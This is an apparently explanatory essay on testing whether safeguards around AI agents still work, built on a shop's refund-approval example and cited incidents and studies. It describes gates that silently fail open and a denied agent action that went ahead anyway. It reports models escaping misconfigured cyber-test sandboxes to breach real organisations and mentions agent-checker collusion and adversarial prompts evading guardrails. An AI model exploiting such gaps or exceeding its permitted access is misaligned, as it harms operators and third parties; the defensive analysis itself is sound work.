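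Meiklejohn had added a hook, a small program that would stop an agent from uploading a change without a permit. But the hook ran only in copies of the project where someone had installed it, and installing it didn't help an agent finish its task. After each failure, Meiklejohn approved another fix, usually written by Claude. Many of these fixes were more instructions or optional scripts. They looked like progress to Meiklejohn, who had already published an essay arguing that written rules don't restrain agents.

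This is one developer's account of one project, but Jeon ran into the same weakness. Jeon's repository contained a hook meant to check each change for confidential terms. The file was in place and marked as executable, but nobody had applied the setting that points the version-control software to it. The hook had therefore never run in that copy of the repository, and the only checks were those Jeon ran by hand. Jeon discovered this only when answering a question about the setting.

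If the shop's agent holds the password to the payment company's system, it can send refunds without approval, even if its instructions require approval. If only the gateway holds the password and the agent has no other way to send money, every refund has to pass the rule.

### When no answer looks like good news

*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* reports a failure in an automated security operations centre (SOC) run by its author, Vobbili. A SOC examines alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. In this one, a language model assesses each alert and the software posts a card with the verdict in a team chat room.

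One afternoon, the computer running the main model failed. The software switched to a backup model as designed, but the backup returned verdicts with every field empty. An empty verdict was still valid data, so nothing raised an error. The next program posted a card only if the verdict field was filled in, so it treated every alert as having nothing to report.

No cards appeared in the chat room for most of an hour, while every dashboard showed green. Then a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. Vobbili spent the first 20 minutes looking for a fault in the chat software, because that was where the cards were missing. The cards returned as soon as the main model did, so without the colleague's question, the gap might have ended before anyone noticed it.

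*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* found similar logic in published security tools. For example, Rivian's ai-sast treats code as safe unless the model's reply begins with "TRUE". It would therefore treat code as safe if the reply was "Yes, this code is vulnerable" or an apology that the model couldn't read the file.

The refund gateway could make this mistake. To catch split refunds, it adds up all refunds on an order. If the ledger doesn't respond and the software substitutes an empty list, the total is $0, and the gateway approves the next $343 refund.

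### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks everything. Vobbili's monitor failed open, because real alerts passed without anyone seeing them.

A safeguard that fails open inconveniences nobody, so nobody complains. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* recounts a 1975 warning about this from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. If a mechanism works by listing what to forbid, a mistake in it tends to allow too much, and people may not notice in normal use. They therefore recommended listing what to permit and refusing the rest. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) similarly advise that agent systems fail closed when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

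People usually notice quickly when a safeguard fails closed, but they may respond by removing it. At one point, Meiklejohn's hook created a new evidence file during every upload and then refused the upload because a file had changed. This locked out every agent, including the one that had just installed the change.

Later, every page of the app went blank during a concert that its users were following. A normal repair had to pass the permit gate and the other automatic checks first. Meiklejohn couldn't wait ten minutes for that, and bypassed the gate by restoring earlier versions directly on the hosting service. That was probably the right decision, but a team that gets used to bypassing a gate in emergencies may start doing it on busy days. The gate had also failed to prevent the outage. The faulty change had its permit and its evidence, but the tests had checked only the loading screen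 and not the finished page.

People can also miss that a safeguard has failed closed if they expect it to refuse things. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean. In the medical part of one test set, the guard blocked patient registration in every harmless case. Most later steps then failed because no patient was registered, but those failures were logged as a different type.

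Across the whole test set, the guard would have stopped at least one call in 73% of the runs with an attack and 76% of the harmless runs. A team that tested it only on attacks might think it useful and would not know how much ordinary work it blocked.

At the shop, a fault that made every refund look large would send a manager 10,000 approval requests a month instead of 40. She would soon ask somebody to turn the rule off, or start approving everything unread, which wouldn't show in the approval log. Smaller annoyances add up too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's record of running guardrails for coding agents, describes drawbacks including a timer that caused conflicts by repeatedly synchronising files while agents were working on them.

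The shop can reduce the pressure by failing closed only where a mistake is expensive. If the approval software is down, the gateway could hold the one or two refunds a day above $500 and pay the rest. But if the software can't read the amounts, every refund has to wait.

### Settings that changed or never took effect

A manager may have a good reason to weaken a safeguard, such as a rule that refunds above a limit need approval. She might raise the limit during a sale or exempt trusted customers. The rule's code still works, so its tests pass, but the rule stops fewer refunds. Unless someone records why the limit was raised, nobody will know when to lower it again.

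A setting can also appear in the configuration without having any effect. Jeon found an example in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models. An operator could set how long it kept certain stored answers. LiteLLM saved the value but didn't use it when writing to one of its stores, where answers still expired after the default 60 seconds. No error appeared, since stored answers are supposed to expire. Little was at stake in that case, but this kind of software could ignore a $500 spending limit in the same way while the settings page still showed it.

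The isolation of a test environment depends on settings too, and in 2026 two AI companies found that theirs had failed during tests of how well their models could attack computer systems. According to Anthropic, its models ran in these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, which made the isolation more important.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a third party's test environment was misconfigured and that models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The first incident happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It had wrongly believed for roughly three months that the environment was isolated.

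Anthropic found the incidents itself, but only in a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points this out in a letter to Anthropic and argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That argument is a critic's inference, though the dates are consistent with it.

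Routine sampling would probably have missed the affected runs. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six among the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

OpenAI was wrong for a shorter time. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, when they should have been confined to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published an independent review by METR, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was planning one too.

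The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model in August, but in that test the model had internet access by design, so nobody was mistaken about its isolation.

### Updates to the model and changes in traffic

If a safeguard uses a language model, the model's vendor can weaken the safeguard without changing anything at the shop. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces several weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes.

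| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March–7 April | Lower default for how much the model reasons | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March–10 April | Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug then repeated at every turn | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16–20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse code |

Anthropic tested the instruction about short answers internally for several weeks before releasing it, and its standard evaluations showed no loss. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the short-answer line included, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

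The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation at first.

Anthropic says its users made it possible to find the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

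Besides Claude Code, which is not a safeguard, the changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit a shop could use to build a checker. They did not affect Anthropic's API, the direct connection to the model. If a similar change reduced a checker's catch rate from 80% to 77%, three more of the month's 100 bad refunds would get through unnoticed.

*When AI guardrails backfire* (2026) describes a much larger change, found in a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in three months. The study's first version reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, using a narrower set of questions about primes. If nearly every right answer is "prime", a model that only switches its usual answer to "not prime" will seem to have lost the ability altogether. A team that rechecks a safeguard only on bad refunds could misread a change in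 the same way.

A safeguard can also weaken because the work changes, even if the model doesn't. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that in long contexts agents stop obeying instructions about what not to do but still follow instructions about what to do. Suppose the refund agent is told to log every refund and never to reveal another customer's order. If its conversations with customers get longer, it may start to break the second instruction while still logging every refund, and somebody who monitors only the log will see nothing wrong.

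The same can happen to a safeguard that doesn't use a model. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) examined scanners that look for passwords and access keys left in code. It found five defective rules in one scanner and six in another, Gitleaks. All 11 had passed their own projects' tests, because every test put the key in a standard position. One defect affected any key followed by a comma. A team that began storing its keys in comma-separated lists could lose protection without changing the scanner.

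### Routes that nobody added

A safeguard may work as designed and still miss a problem that its design doesn't cover. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a check on a collection of satellite records. The check compared the files the source listed with those the software had loaded, and it immediately found a missing catalogue. It missed a second error, which affected 42 objects, because its list covered only the four main catalogues and the relevant records were in a fifth.

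Jeon's check for confidential terms was similarly limited because it examined only what somebody was about to add to the repository. Jeon had once uploaded a list of revealing terms and then removed it in the next version. The check passed, but the list was still in the previous version, where others could have read it.

A route can stay uncovered for a long time at a large company too. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block requests for help with building biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, describes an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier. The 133 million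 figure is the number of chats without the classifiers, not the number of harmful requests. Testing the classifiers through the customers' route would not have shown whether they ran on contractors' chats.

New routes usually open for ordinary business reasons. The team that gives the refund agent a store-credit tool may never have heard of the approval rule or not think of store credit as a refund. The clerk who compares the payments ledger with the approval log won't find these cases, because store credit never passes through the payment company.

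## Testing whether a safeguard still works

The number of alerts is poor evidence that a safeguard works, because it depends on the number of bad refunds, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, none of which the shop can see directly.

The checker in the earlier example had a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it raised 1,070 flags in a month with 100 bad refunds out of 10,000. If it raises only 1,035 the next month, there are at least three possible explanations.

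| Explanation | Bad refunds | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Bad refunds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refunds went wrong | 50 | 80% | 10% | 1,035 | 10 |
| The checker got worse | 100 | 45% | 10% | 1,035 | 55 |
| The checker raised fewer false alarms | 100 | 80% | 9.6% | 1,035 | 20 |

The drop could also be due to chance, because at these rates the count typically varies by about 30 from month to month even if nothing has changed.

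To tell the three explanations apart, somebody has to examine refunds that the checker passed, or send it refunds already known to be good or bad. A log of a million refunds would give the shop a more precise flagged share, but all three explanations predict the same share. An unlabelled log shows how many refunds the checker let through (here, 8,965) but not how many of those it should have stopped. Investigating every flag would identify the false alarms, but 40 confirmed faults could still be 80% of 50 bad refunds or 40% of 100.

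Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a gate whose alert count was especially misleading. In 100 test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, the gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Nobody had connected the gate to the model that judged the quality of the conversations. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed condition. In a set of 220 conversations, the model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but none of those records caused the gate to fail a conversation.

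An earlier set of 381 conversations had produced 121 gate failures, all of them cases where the agent returned no response. A manager who saw the failures drop from 121 to zero might have concluded that the agent was handling orders better. The 23 defects are one team's judgement of one system, but the missing connection doesn't depend on that judgement. According to the study, the usual statistical correction also can't recover the true defect rate from a count of zero, because there are no flags to scale up.

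The absence of failures is stronger evidence that a safeguard works if there is also a record of the safeguard blocking something. Gutierrez Public Lab's *Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* (2026), one practitioner's report, describes an email fault that occurred five times before a guard was added and never afterwards. The log showed four blocked attempts, so the agent had kept trying and the guard had stopped it. But the audit had no data on 140 of the 150 kinds of failure it listed.

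### Five tests and their gaps

The shop can test its approval rule in five ways, and none of them is sufficient alone.

| Test | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the running configuration with the approved one | A missing rule, or a limit raised to $5,000 | Amounts that arrive in dollars instead of cents |
| Require a regular sign of life | A gateway that has stopped checking refunds | A gateway that checks them wrongly |
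| Send known-bad refunds | A rule that lets them through | A fault that none of the test refunds triggers |
| Send known-good refunds | A rule that blocks legitimate refunds | A rule that lets bad refunds through |
| Compare outcomes with the system of record | A real refund that went out unapproved | A fault that no real refund has triggered yet |

The first two are cheap enough to run all day. If either fails, the shop has found a problem before sending any test refunds.

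### Comparing the configuration

The managers first need an approved list of rules and limits. A small program can then compare the rules the gateway is using with that list, when the gateway starts and every hour after that. Reading the configuration file isn't enough, because a rule can be in the file without having loaded.

The program should compare the full text of the rules, or its digest. Counting the rules or measuring the file's size would miss a limit raised from 50000 cents to 90000. Checking length would also have missed most of the changes to the web pages that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss, since 294 of the 298 that changed kept the same length.

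Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* is a ready-made alert for companies that run AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Every five minutes, it searches the last six minutes of the account's log for four commands that can delete or change a guardrail. A person then has to check what changed and whether anyone authorised it, because the update command can either tighten or loosen a guardrail.

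This alert detects changes to the guardrail, but not whether applications still call it. If a programmer edits an application to stop calling the guardrail, none of the four commands appears in the log. The shop's comparison should therefore include the settings of every program that can send a refund.

Even a complete match can't reveal a fault outside the configuration, such as amounts that start to arrive in dollars.

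### Requiring a sign of life

A heartbeat is a message that a working safeguard sends at fixed intervals. A separate system raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive, as happens when the safeguard stops completely.

A safeguard's status message should depend on the work the safeguard actually does. A simple timer can keep reporting "running" long after the gateway has stopped reading refunds. A more useful message reports how many refunds the gateway has received and how many it has decided since the last message. Vobbili's security monitor kept receiving alerts while its backup model returned empty verdicts. Comparing the number of alerts received with the number of usable verdicts would have exposed the fault quickly.

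The count should cover every refund the gateway checks, including small ones. With only 40 large refunds a month, about one day in four would have none, so a day with nothing held for approval is normal. But the gateway handles about 14 refunds of all sizes an hour on average, so it is worth investigating if a usually busy afternoon hour has none.

### Sending known-bad tests

A known-bad test checks a safeguard by sending a harmless input that it must catch if it is working, along the same path as real inputs. The standard one for antivirus software is the EICAR test file, a 68-character text that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. Someone testing an email scanner can email herself the file. If it arrives, the scanner is off or isn't reading attachments. If the scanner blocks it, she knows that it is working on her email, but not that it would recognise a new virus.

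Airports use a similar method to test people. Software inserts fake images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray pictures of real passengers' bags. The screener doesn't know which pictures have been altered until she has decided about the bag. The software then reveals the fake and records whether she caught it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could hardly estimate a screener's catch rate any other way.

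For the shop, the obvious known-bad test is a $686 refund without approval, on an order that the shop placed itself. The test should use the same login, tool and gateway as any other refund. Other tests can target specific weaknesses:

- a refund of $500.01
- two refunds of $343 on one order
- a $686 refund whose approval belongs to a different order
- the second $343 refund on an order while the ledger is unavailable
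- $686 in store credit

*Boundary* cases such as the first are useful because mistakes in a rule often affect only amounts close to the limit.

The tester should check whether the forbidden action happened, for example whether money moved, because a safeguard can deny an action without anything enforcing the denial. Epic28 found this fault in its own security product, Raucle. When an agent attempted a forbidden action, Raucle's gate correctly denied it by raising an error. But LangChain, the toolkit that ran the agent, treated the error as a warning and continued, so the action went ahead. The only trace was a line in a log. The fix required two settings, one of which makes LangChain pass the error on and stop the action.

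A test that checked only Raucle's decision would have passed. For the refund test, the tester has to confirm in the payment company's ledger that no money was paid out. Checking the ledger also covers later steps that can undo a decision, such as a list of trusted customers that releases the $686 after the rule has held it.

Planted faults can be necessary even when there are plenty of records from normal use. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examined thirteen automatic checks in a working system, but only one had labels for the specific fault it was meant to catch. According to the paper, validating the other twelve would require planted failures or suitable labels. The paper's general measure of good and bad outcomes was based partly on an absence of complaints, which is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

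### Sending known-good tests

If the gateway loses its connection to the payment company, it blocks every refund, so it passes every test that uses a refund it should block. *Bounded Loops* considers a gate that accepts everything worse than one that rejects everything, because accepting everything also certifies broken work as done. That seems right for refunds above $500, but a shop that never pays refunds will soon have trouble with customers who are owed them.

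A known-bad test can also pass because the request never reached the safeguard. In its work on how agents handle sensitive data, Singapore's AI safety institute warns that an agent that fails to carry out its task leaks nothing, so it may falsely appear safe (Singapore AISI, 2026). Similarly, if the test agent's login has expired, the $686 stays in the account whether or not the approval rule works.

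The shop can avoid this mistake by sending two $686 refunds that differ only in whether a manager has approved them. If only the approved refund goes through, the rule has worked in this case. If both go through, it has failed. If neither does, something else is blocking refunds, so the shop can't tell from this test whether the rule works. A $40 refund and one of exactly $500 should also go through without approval.

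### Comparing outcomes with the system of record

The clerk's comparison of the payments ledger with the approval log uses real refunds, so it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. Its main drawback is that it finds an unapproved refund only after the money has been paid. It also can't reveal a broken rule until a real violation occurs, whereas a known-bad test can do so even in a month with no large refunds.

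The clerk shouldn't take the amounts from the gateway's own log. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) explains why, using a gate that reviews an agent's proposed changes to a simulated distillation process. The study identified unsafe proposals by recalculating from the safety margins that the gate had logged. The gate's detection rate was 100%, but the paper points out that this was true by construction and describes the exercise as a check of the log's consistency. In every repetition of one case study, the gate passed the early steps of a sequence that later became unsafe.

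The shop's dollar-and-cent fault would have the same effect. A clerk who repeated the calculation from the gateway's log would get the same result as the gateway, but she would see a $686 payment without an approval in the payment company's ledger.

She also needs records for every way value can leave the shop, including store credit. It helps if someone other than the gateway's programmers lists those routes, because the programmers may know only the ones they built.

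### Tests that mislead or do damage

A test is misleading if it takes a different route from real refunds. Payment companies offer test modes that move no money, but a gateway connected to one may have different settings from the live gateway. Someone may also have put the test customer on the trusted list to stop repeated approval requests. Testing with ordinary-looking orders on the live gateway, and varying the amounts and wording, is more reliable.

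Nothing the gateway reads should identify a refund as a test. If a special code made the gateway treat test refunds differently, anyone who learned the code could use it to get a real refund through. The shop can keep a separate list of test orders and use it afterwards to remove them from the accounts and statistics.

Tests also go out of date. A list of tests written before the agent could issue store credit won't cover store credit, so whoever adds a tool or changes a limit should update the tests at the same time. A test can also be useless from the start. To check, a programmer can switch off the rule in a copy of the gateway and run the test, which should now fail. If it still passes, something other than the rule is producing the result.

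If the safeguard fails to block a known-bad test refund, real money moves, so the shop should send these refunds to an account it owns and limit how many can be outstanding at once. Other known-bad tests can do more lasting harm. The AI companies' models, for example, got out of misconfigured cyber tests and broke into real organisations.

Testing also takes staff time and attention. If the shop sent 300 test requests a month to the manager who approves its 40 real ones, nearly nine in ten would be fake, and she might reasonably stop reading them closely. The tester could withdraw most of the test requests once the gateway has held them, leaving a few each month that clearly deserve rejection. These would test whether the manager reads what she approves.

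### How many tests are enough

Suppose the shop uses a model to detect split refunds, and the model catches all 300 in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share *m* of such refunds, the chance that it catches all 300 is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The test therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence.

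If a safeguard misses nothing in testing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. That limit is about 10% after 30 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the bad refunds the shop cares about. Three hundred copies of one refund aren't such a sample. If the safeguard is a fixed rule, it will give the same answer every time, so the copies amount to a single test. If it's a model, its answers may vary, but the copies still don't show whether it catches other kinds of split refund.

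For a package of rules, it matters more which rules the tests cover. If 10% of the rules haven't loaded and the shop tests five at random, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five tests pass. If only one rule out of 40 is missing, that chance is 87.5%. The shop should therefore test every rule, which takes only 40 tests.

The tester also has to check which rule blocked each input. A $686 refund to a customer with no order might break both the approval rule and a rule that requires a valid order number. If the approval rule is missing, the order-number rule still blocks the refund, and the test appears to pass.

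### How often to test

An emergency shutdown valve that has seized looks normal until somebody tries to close it. IEC 61508, an industrial standard for functional safety, accounts for such hidden failures through the interval between tests.

If a failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, it lasts for half the interval on average before a test finds it. For a single safeguard, this gives:

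> Share of time failed ≈ failures per year × test interval in years ÷ 2

Suppose the approval rule fails silently twice a year and stays broken until a test finds the fault. The shop handles 480 refunds a year above $500.

| Test interval | Share of time failed | Large refunds handled without a working rule |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 57% | About 270 |
| One month | 8% | About 40 |
| One week | 2% | About 9 |
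| One day | 0.3% | About 1 |

The approximation is accurate only when failures are rare within one interval. It would give 100% for yearly tests, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), where λ is the number of failures per year and T is the interval in years. A shop that relies on its annual audit to find these failures would have no working approval rule for more than half the year.

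The approximation also assumes that the test finds every kind of failure. Suppose the daily test finds only 90% of failures, and the annual audit finds the rest. The failures the test misses occur 0.2 times a year and last about six months each, so the rule is broken about 10% of the time. That is worse than the 8% from a monthly test that finds everything. A shop that already tests every day would probably gain more from adding the missing cases to its test than from testing every hour.

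Two failures a year is an invented figure, and the shop won't know its real rate at first. Failures are also unlikely to be evenly spread, since many follow a change. The shop should run the full set of tests after every update to the gateway, the model or the payment connection, as well as on a schedule.

### A formal assessment

An organisation that needs a formal assessment can use SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to assessing security and privacy controls. It covers information systems in general, and its three methods are examine, interview and test. For the approval rule, an assessor could examine the configuration and the approval log, interview the manager about how she makes decisions, and test the gateway with an unapproved refund.

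Each method can reveal something the others miss. An interview might show that the manager approves requests without reading them. A test can show that the gateway doesn't stop every unapproved refund, even though the manager may believe it does. The assessor can choose how thoroughly to apply each method, so a small shop doesn't need the same assessment as a bank.

The guide has two possible findings for each requirement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor who can't get enough information to decide records "other than satisfied".

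### What proof that a guardrail ran can show

A partner company may want to know whether the shop uses the guardrail it advertises. Attestation lets the shop prove that a particular version of the guardrail processed a request, without giving the partner access to its systems. The partner then knows that the shop didn't skip the guardrail for that request or replace it with a weaker one.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, cites work on this kind of proof, called *Proof-of-Guardrail*, and notes that proving a guardrail ran is different from proving safety. In Raucle's fault, for example, the gate ran and correctly denied the action, but the action still went ahead. A proof that the gate had run would have been genuine. A proof for one request also can't show that other requests took the same route.

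Koch's main example is a purchasing agent that needs human approval for purchases above €5,000. The evidence Koch suggests is an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter. These would be good evidence that someone approved a particular purchase, but not that someone approved every purchase above the limit. Koch proposes a design method and has not tested it on a working agent.

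### Attackers who look for gaps

A test set built from past mistakes is a reasonable guide to future mistakes, but an attacker will look for an input the set doesn't cover. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that such an input always exists. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, describes it as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

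The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
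3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

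The checker therefore can't verify these statements, although many are true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion seems to go further than the proof. The statement the checker can't verify is about program length, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A guardrail that refused every prompt would stop every attack but be useless, so a proof about useful guardrails would have to include the requirement that they let legitimate prompts through.

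Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a limited length. One of its two cases has a further problem, because the statement about program length is false there, so the checker doesn't miss a truth by failing to verify it. It is easier to accept the practical point that even limited prompts can be so long that nobody could test every possible one.

The paper's advice doesn't depend on the theorem. People can phrase a forbidden request as a poem, a role-play or a series of innocent-looking questions, and a fixed list of rules is unlikely to anticipate every version. Vassilev also cites a study in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

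This matters most for safeguards that interpret language. A working gateway that only compares numbers would block an unapproved $686, so an attacker would have to find another route or change what the gateway receives.

Vassilev recommends using red teams to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, and updating the guardrails after each discovery. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also advises organisations to prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The shop could add every newly discovered attack to its known-bad tests. It could also limit the total that the agent can refund in a day, which would reduce the loss from an attack that the tests don't cover.

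## Setting the level of proof and acting when it is not met

The shop can't run every check on every refund, so its managers have to decide in advance how much evidence each kind needs and what to do when that evidence is missing.

### Rating an audit by its lowest grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the checker, what the checker shares with the agent, and who could have altered the records, and use the lowest of the three grades as its overall rating. They reason that one weakness could be enough for someone to get an undeserved clean report, whether by pressuring the checker, hiding an instruction that fools both models, or rewriting a log.

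Averaging the grades hides such weaknesses. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor (grade 3), but the auditor uses the same model as the agent (grade 0) and reads only the agent's reports (grade 0). The average is 1, which suggests some assurance, but the lowest grade is 0, and this auditor would miss most of what the agent missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare outside and internal audits using a mathematical model that covers four faults in an agent that checks invoices: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, a rewritten log, and secret cooperation between the agent and its checker. Ordinary logs can reveal the first two, but detecting the last two requires tamper-evident records.

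| Audit | Grades (control, sharing, records) | Average grade | Hidden instruction found and reported | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 1.33 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
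| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Grade 2 on everything | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% |

These percentages are calculated from assumed values, not measured in a real audit. With other plausible values, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 0% for the same audit doesn't change, because the model treats a rewritten log as undetectable to anyone who has only the provider's logs.

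Ranking by average grade puts the regulator's auditor above the audit with grade 2 on everything, even though the regulator's auditor would never detect a rewritten log. Ranking by lowest grade puts the two in the correct order. The average overrated the audit relative to its modelled worst case in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

### Doubts about fixed minimums

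Besides the minimum of grade 2 for high-risk systems, Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of grade 1 on all three questions for low-risk systems. For safety-critical systems, they suggest grade 3 for control, 2 for sharing and 3 for records. But they doubt these thresholds because a fixed minimum can reject the better audit. An audit that just meets the safety-critical minimum finds and reports 50.9% of the faults it handles worst. An audit with grade 2 for control, 3 for sharing and 2 for records fails that minimum but reaches 77.3%.

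The lowest grade also hides large differences. The internal team with attested records and the regulator's auditor with the provider's logs both have a lowest grade of 1, but the team's worst case is 51.6% and the auditor's is 0%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary.

For a shop, the lowest grade is probably most useful for deciding what to fix next. To decide how much to check a particular job, the managers could ask how anyone would find out if the agent's summary were subtly wrong. This question comes from *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a practitioner's account of supervising agents. After an agent reported deleting 474 files, the author counted the deletions in the version history, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. The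 agent's report was correct. The author checks less when an agent has only read files, because a mistake there does less damage.

### When a second check makes things worse

Adding a check can raise the share of bad items among those that pass. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are bad. One check removes 40 of the bad refunds and no good ones. A second check then rejects 5% of the good refunds.

| | Good refunds | Bad refunds | Share bad |
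|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| After one check | 950 | 10 | 1.04% |
| After two, if the second misses the same ten | 902.5 | 10 | 1.10% |
| After two, if the second catches eight of the ten | 902.5 | 2 | 0.22% |

If the second check misses the same ten, it stops no bad refunds and delays about 48 good ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a proof by Toeda that this happens whenever a second check repeats all the misses and rejects any good items. To lower the share of bad refunds among those approved, the second check has to reject the remaining bad refunds more often than it rejects good ones. A check that does well on ordinary bad refunds can still fail to do this, because the ten that remain are the difficult ones.

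The result also depends on what happens to the rejected refunds. Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that false rejections only cause delay when the agent redoes the rejected work. In the refund example, that is true if a clerk reviews the rejected refunds and releases the good ones, which brings the share of bad refunds back to 1.04%. But if the agent tries again, with the same error rate, until both checks accept the result, 1.10% of the refunds that pass will still be bad.

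*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* gives a real example of repeated misses. Two programs with different languages and data structures agreed on seven published counts of satellites, but three of the counts were wrong, one more than four times too high. Both programs had imported the same list of constants, which contained a misreading of the source catalogue. The paper recommends listing every definition that two checks share and comparing each with its original source. At the shop, that list would include what counts as a refund and when the 30-day return period begins.

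Repeating a check many times can make the answers that pass less reliable. In one of Han's calculations, half of an agent's answers are right, and each check passes on average 67% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass one check, 69% are right. The share peaks at 79% for answers that pass five checks and falls to 62% for those that pass twenty. The wrong answers that get through the early checks are mostly ones this kind of checker tends to accept, while each further check rejects more of the right ones. If the checks made their mistakes independently, the share would approach 100%. Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data.

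The shop can estimate how much a second run of its model judge would help by running the judge twice on 100 refunds that the shop knows the agent got wrong. If the judge passes 20 each time and 18 of them are the same, the second run catches only 2 of the 20 errors that the first run missed.

Checking fewer cases can also help. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of agents that vote on each answer. In 10% of cases, the agents share a fault and the checker is always wrong. Without a checker, the vote is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Checking every case raises the error rate to 11.80%, but checking only the closest votes, about 8% of cases, lowers it to 10.39%. A weak checker is most useful where the agents disagree, because elsewhere it may overturn a correct answer.

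### Accepting work above a confidence threshold

Many systems attach a confidence score to each result. The shop could pay refunds automatically when the score is above a threshold and send the rest to a clerk.

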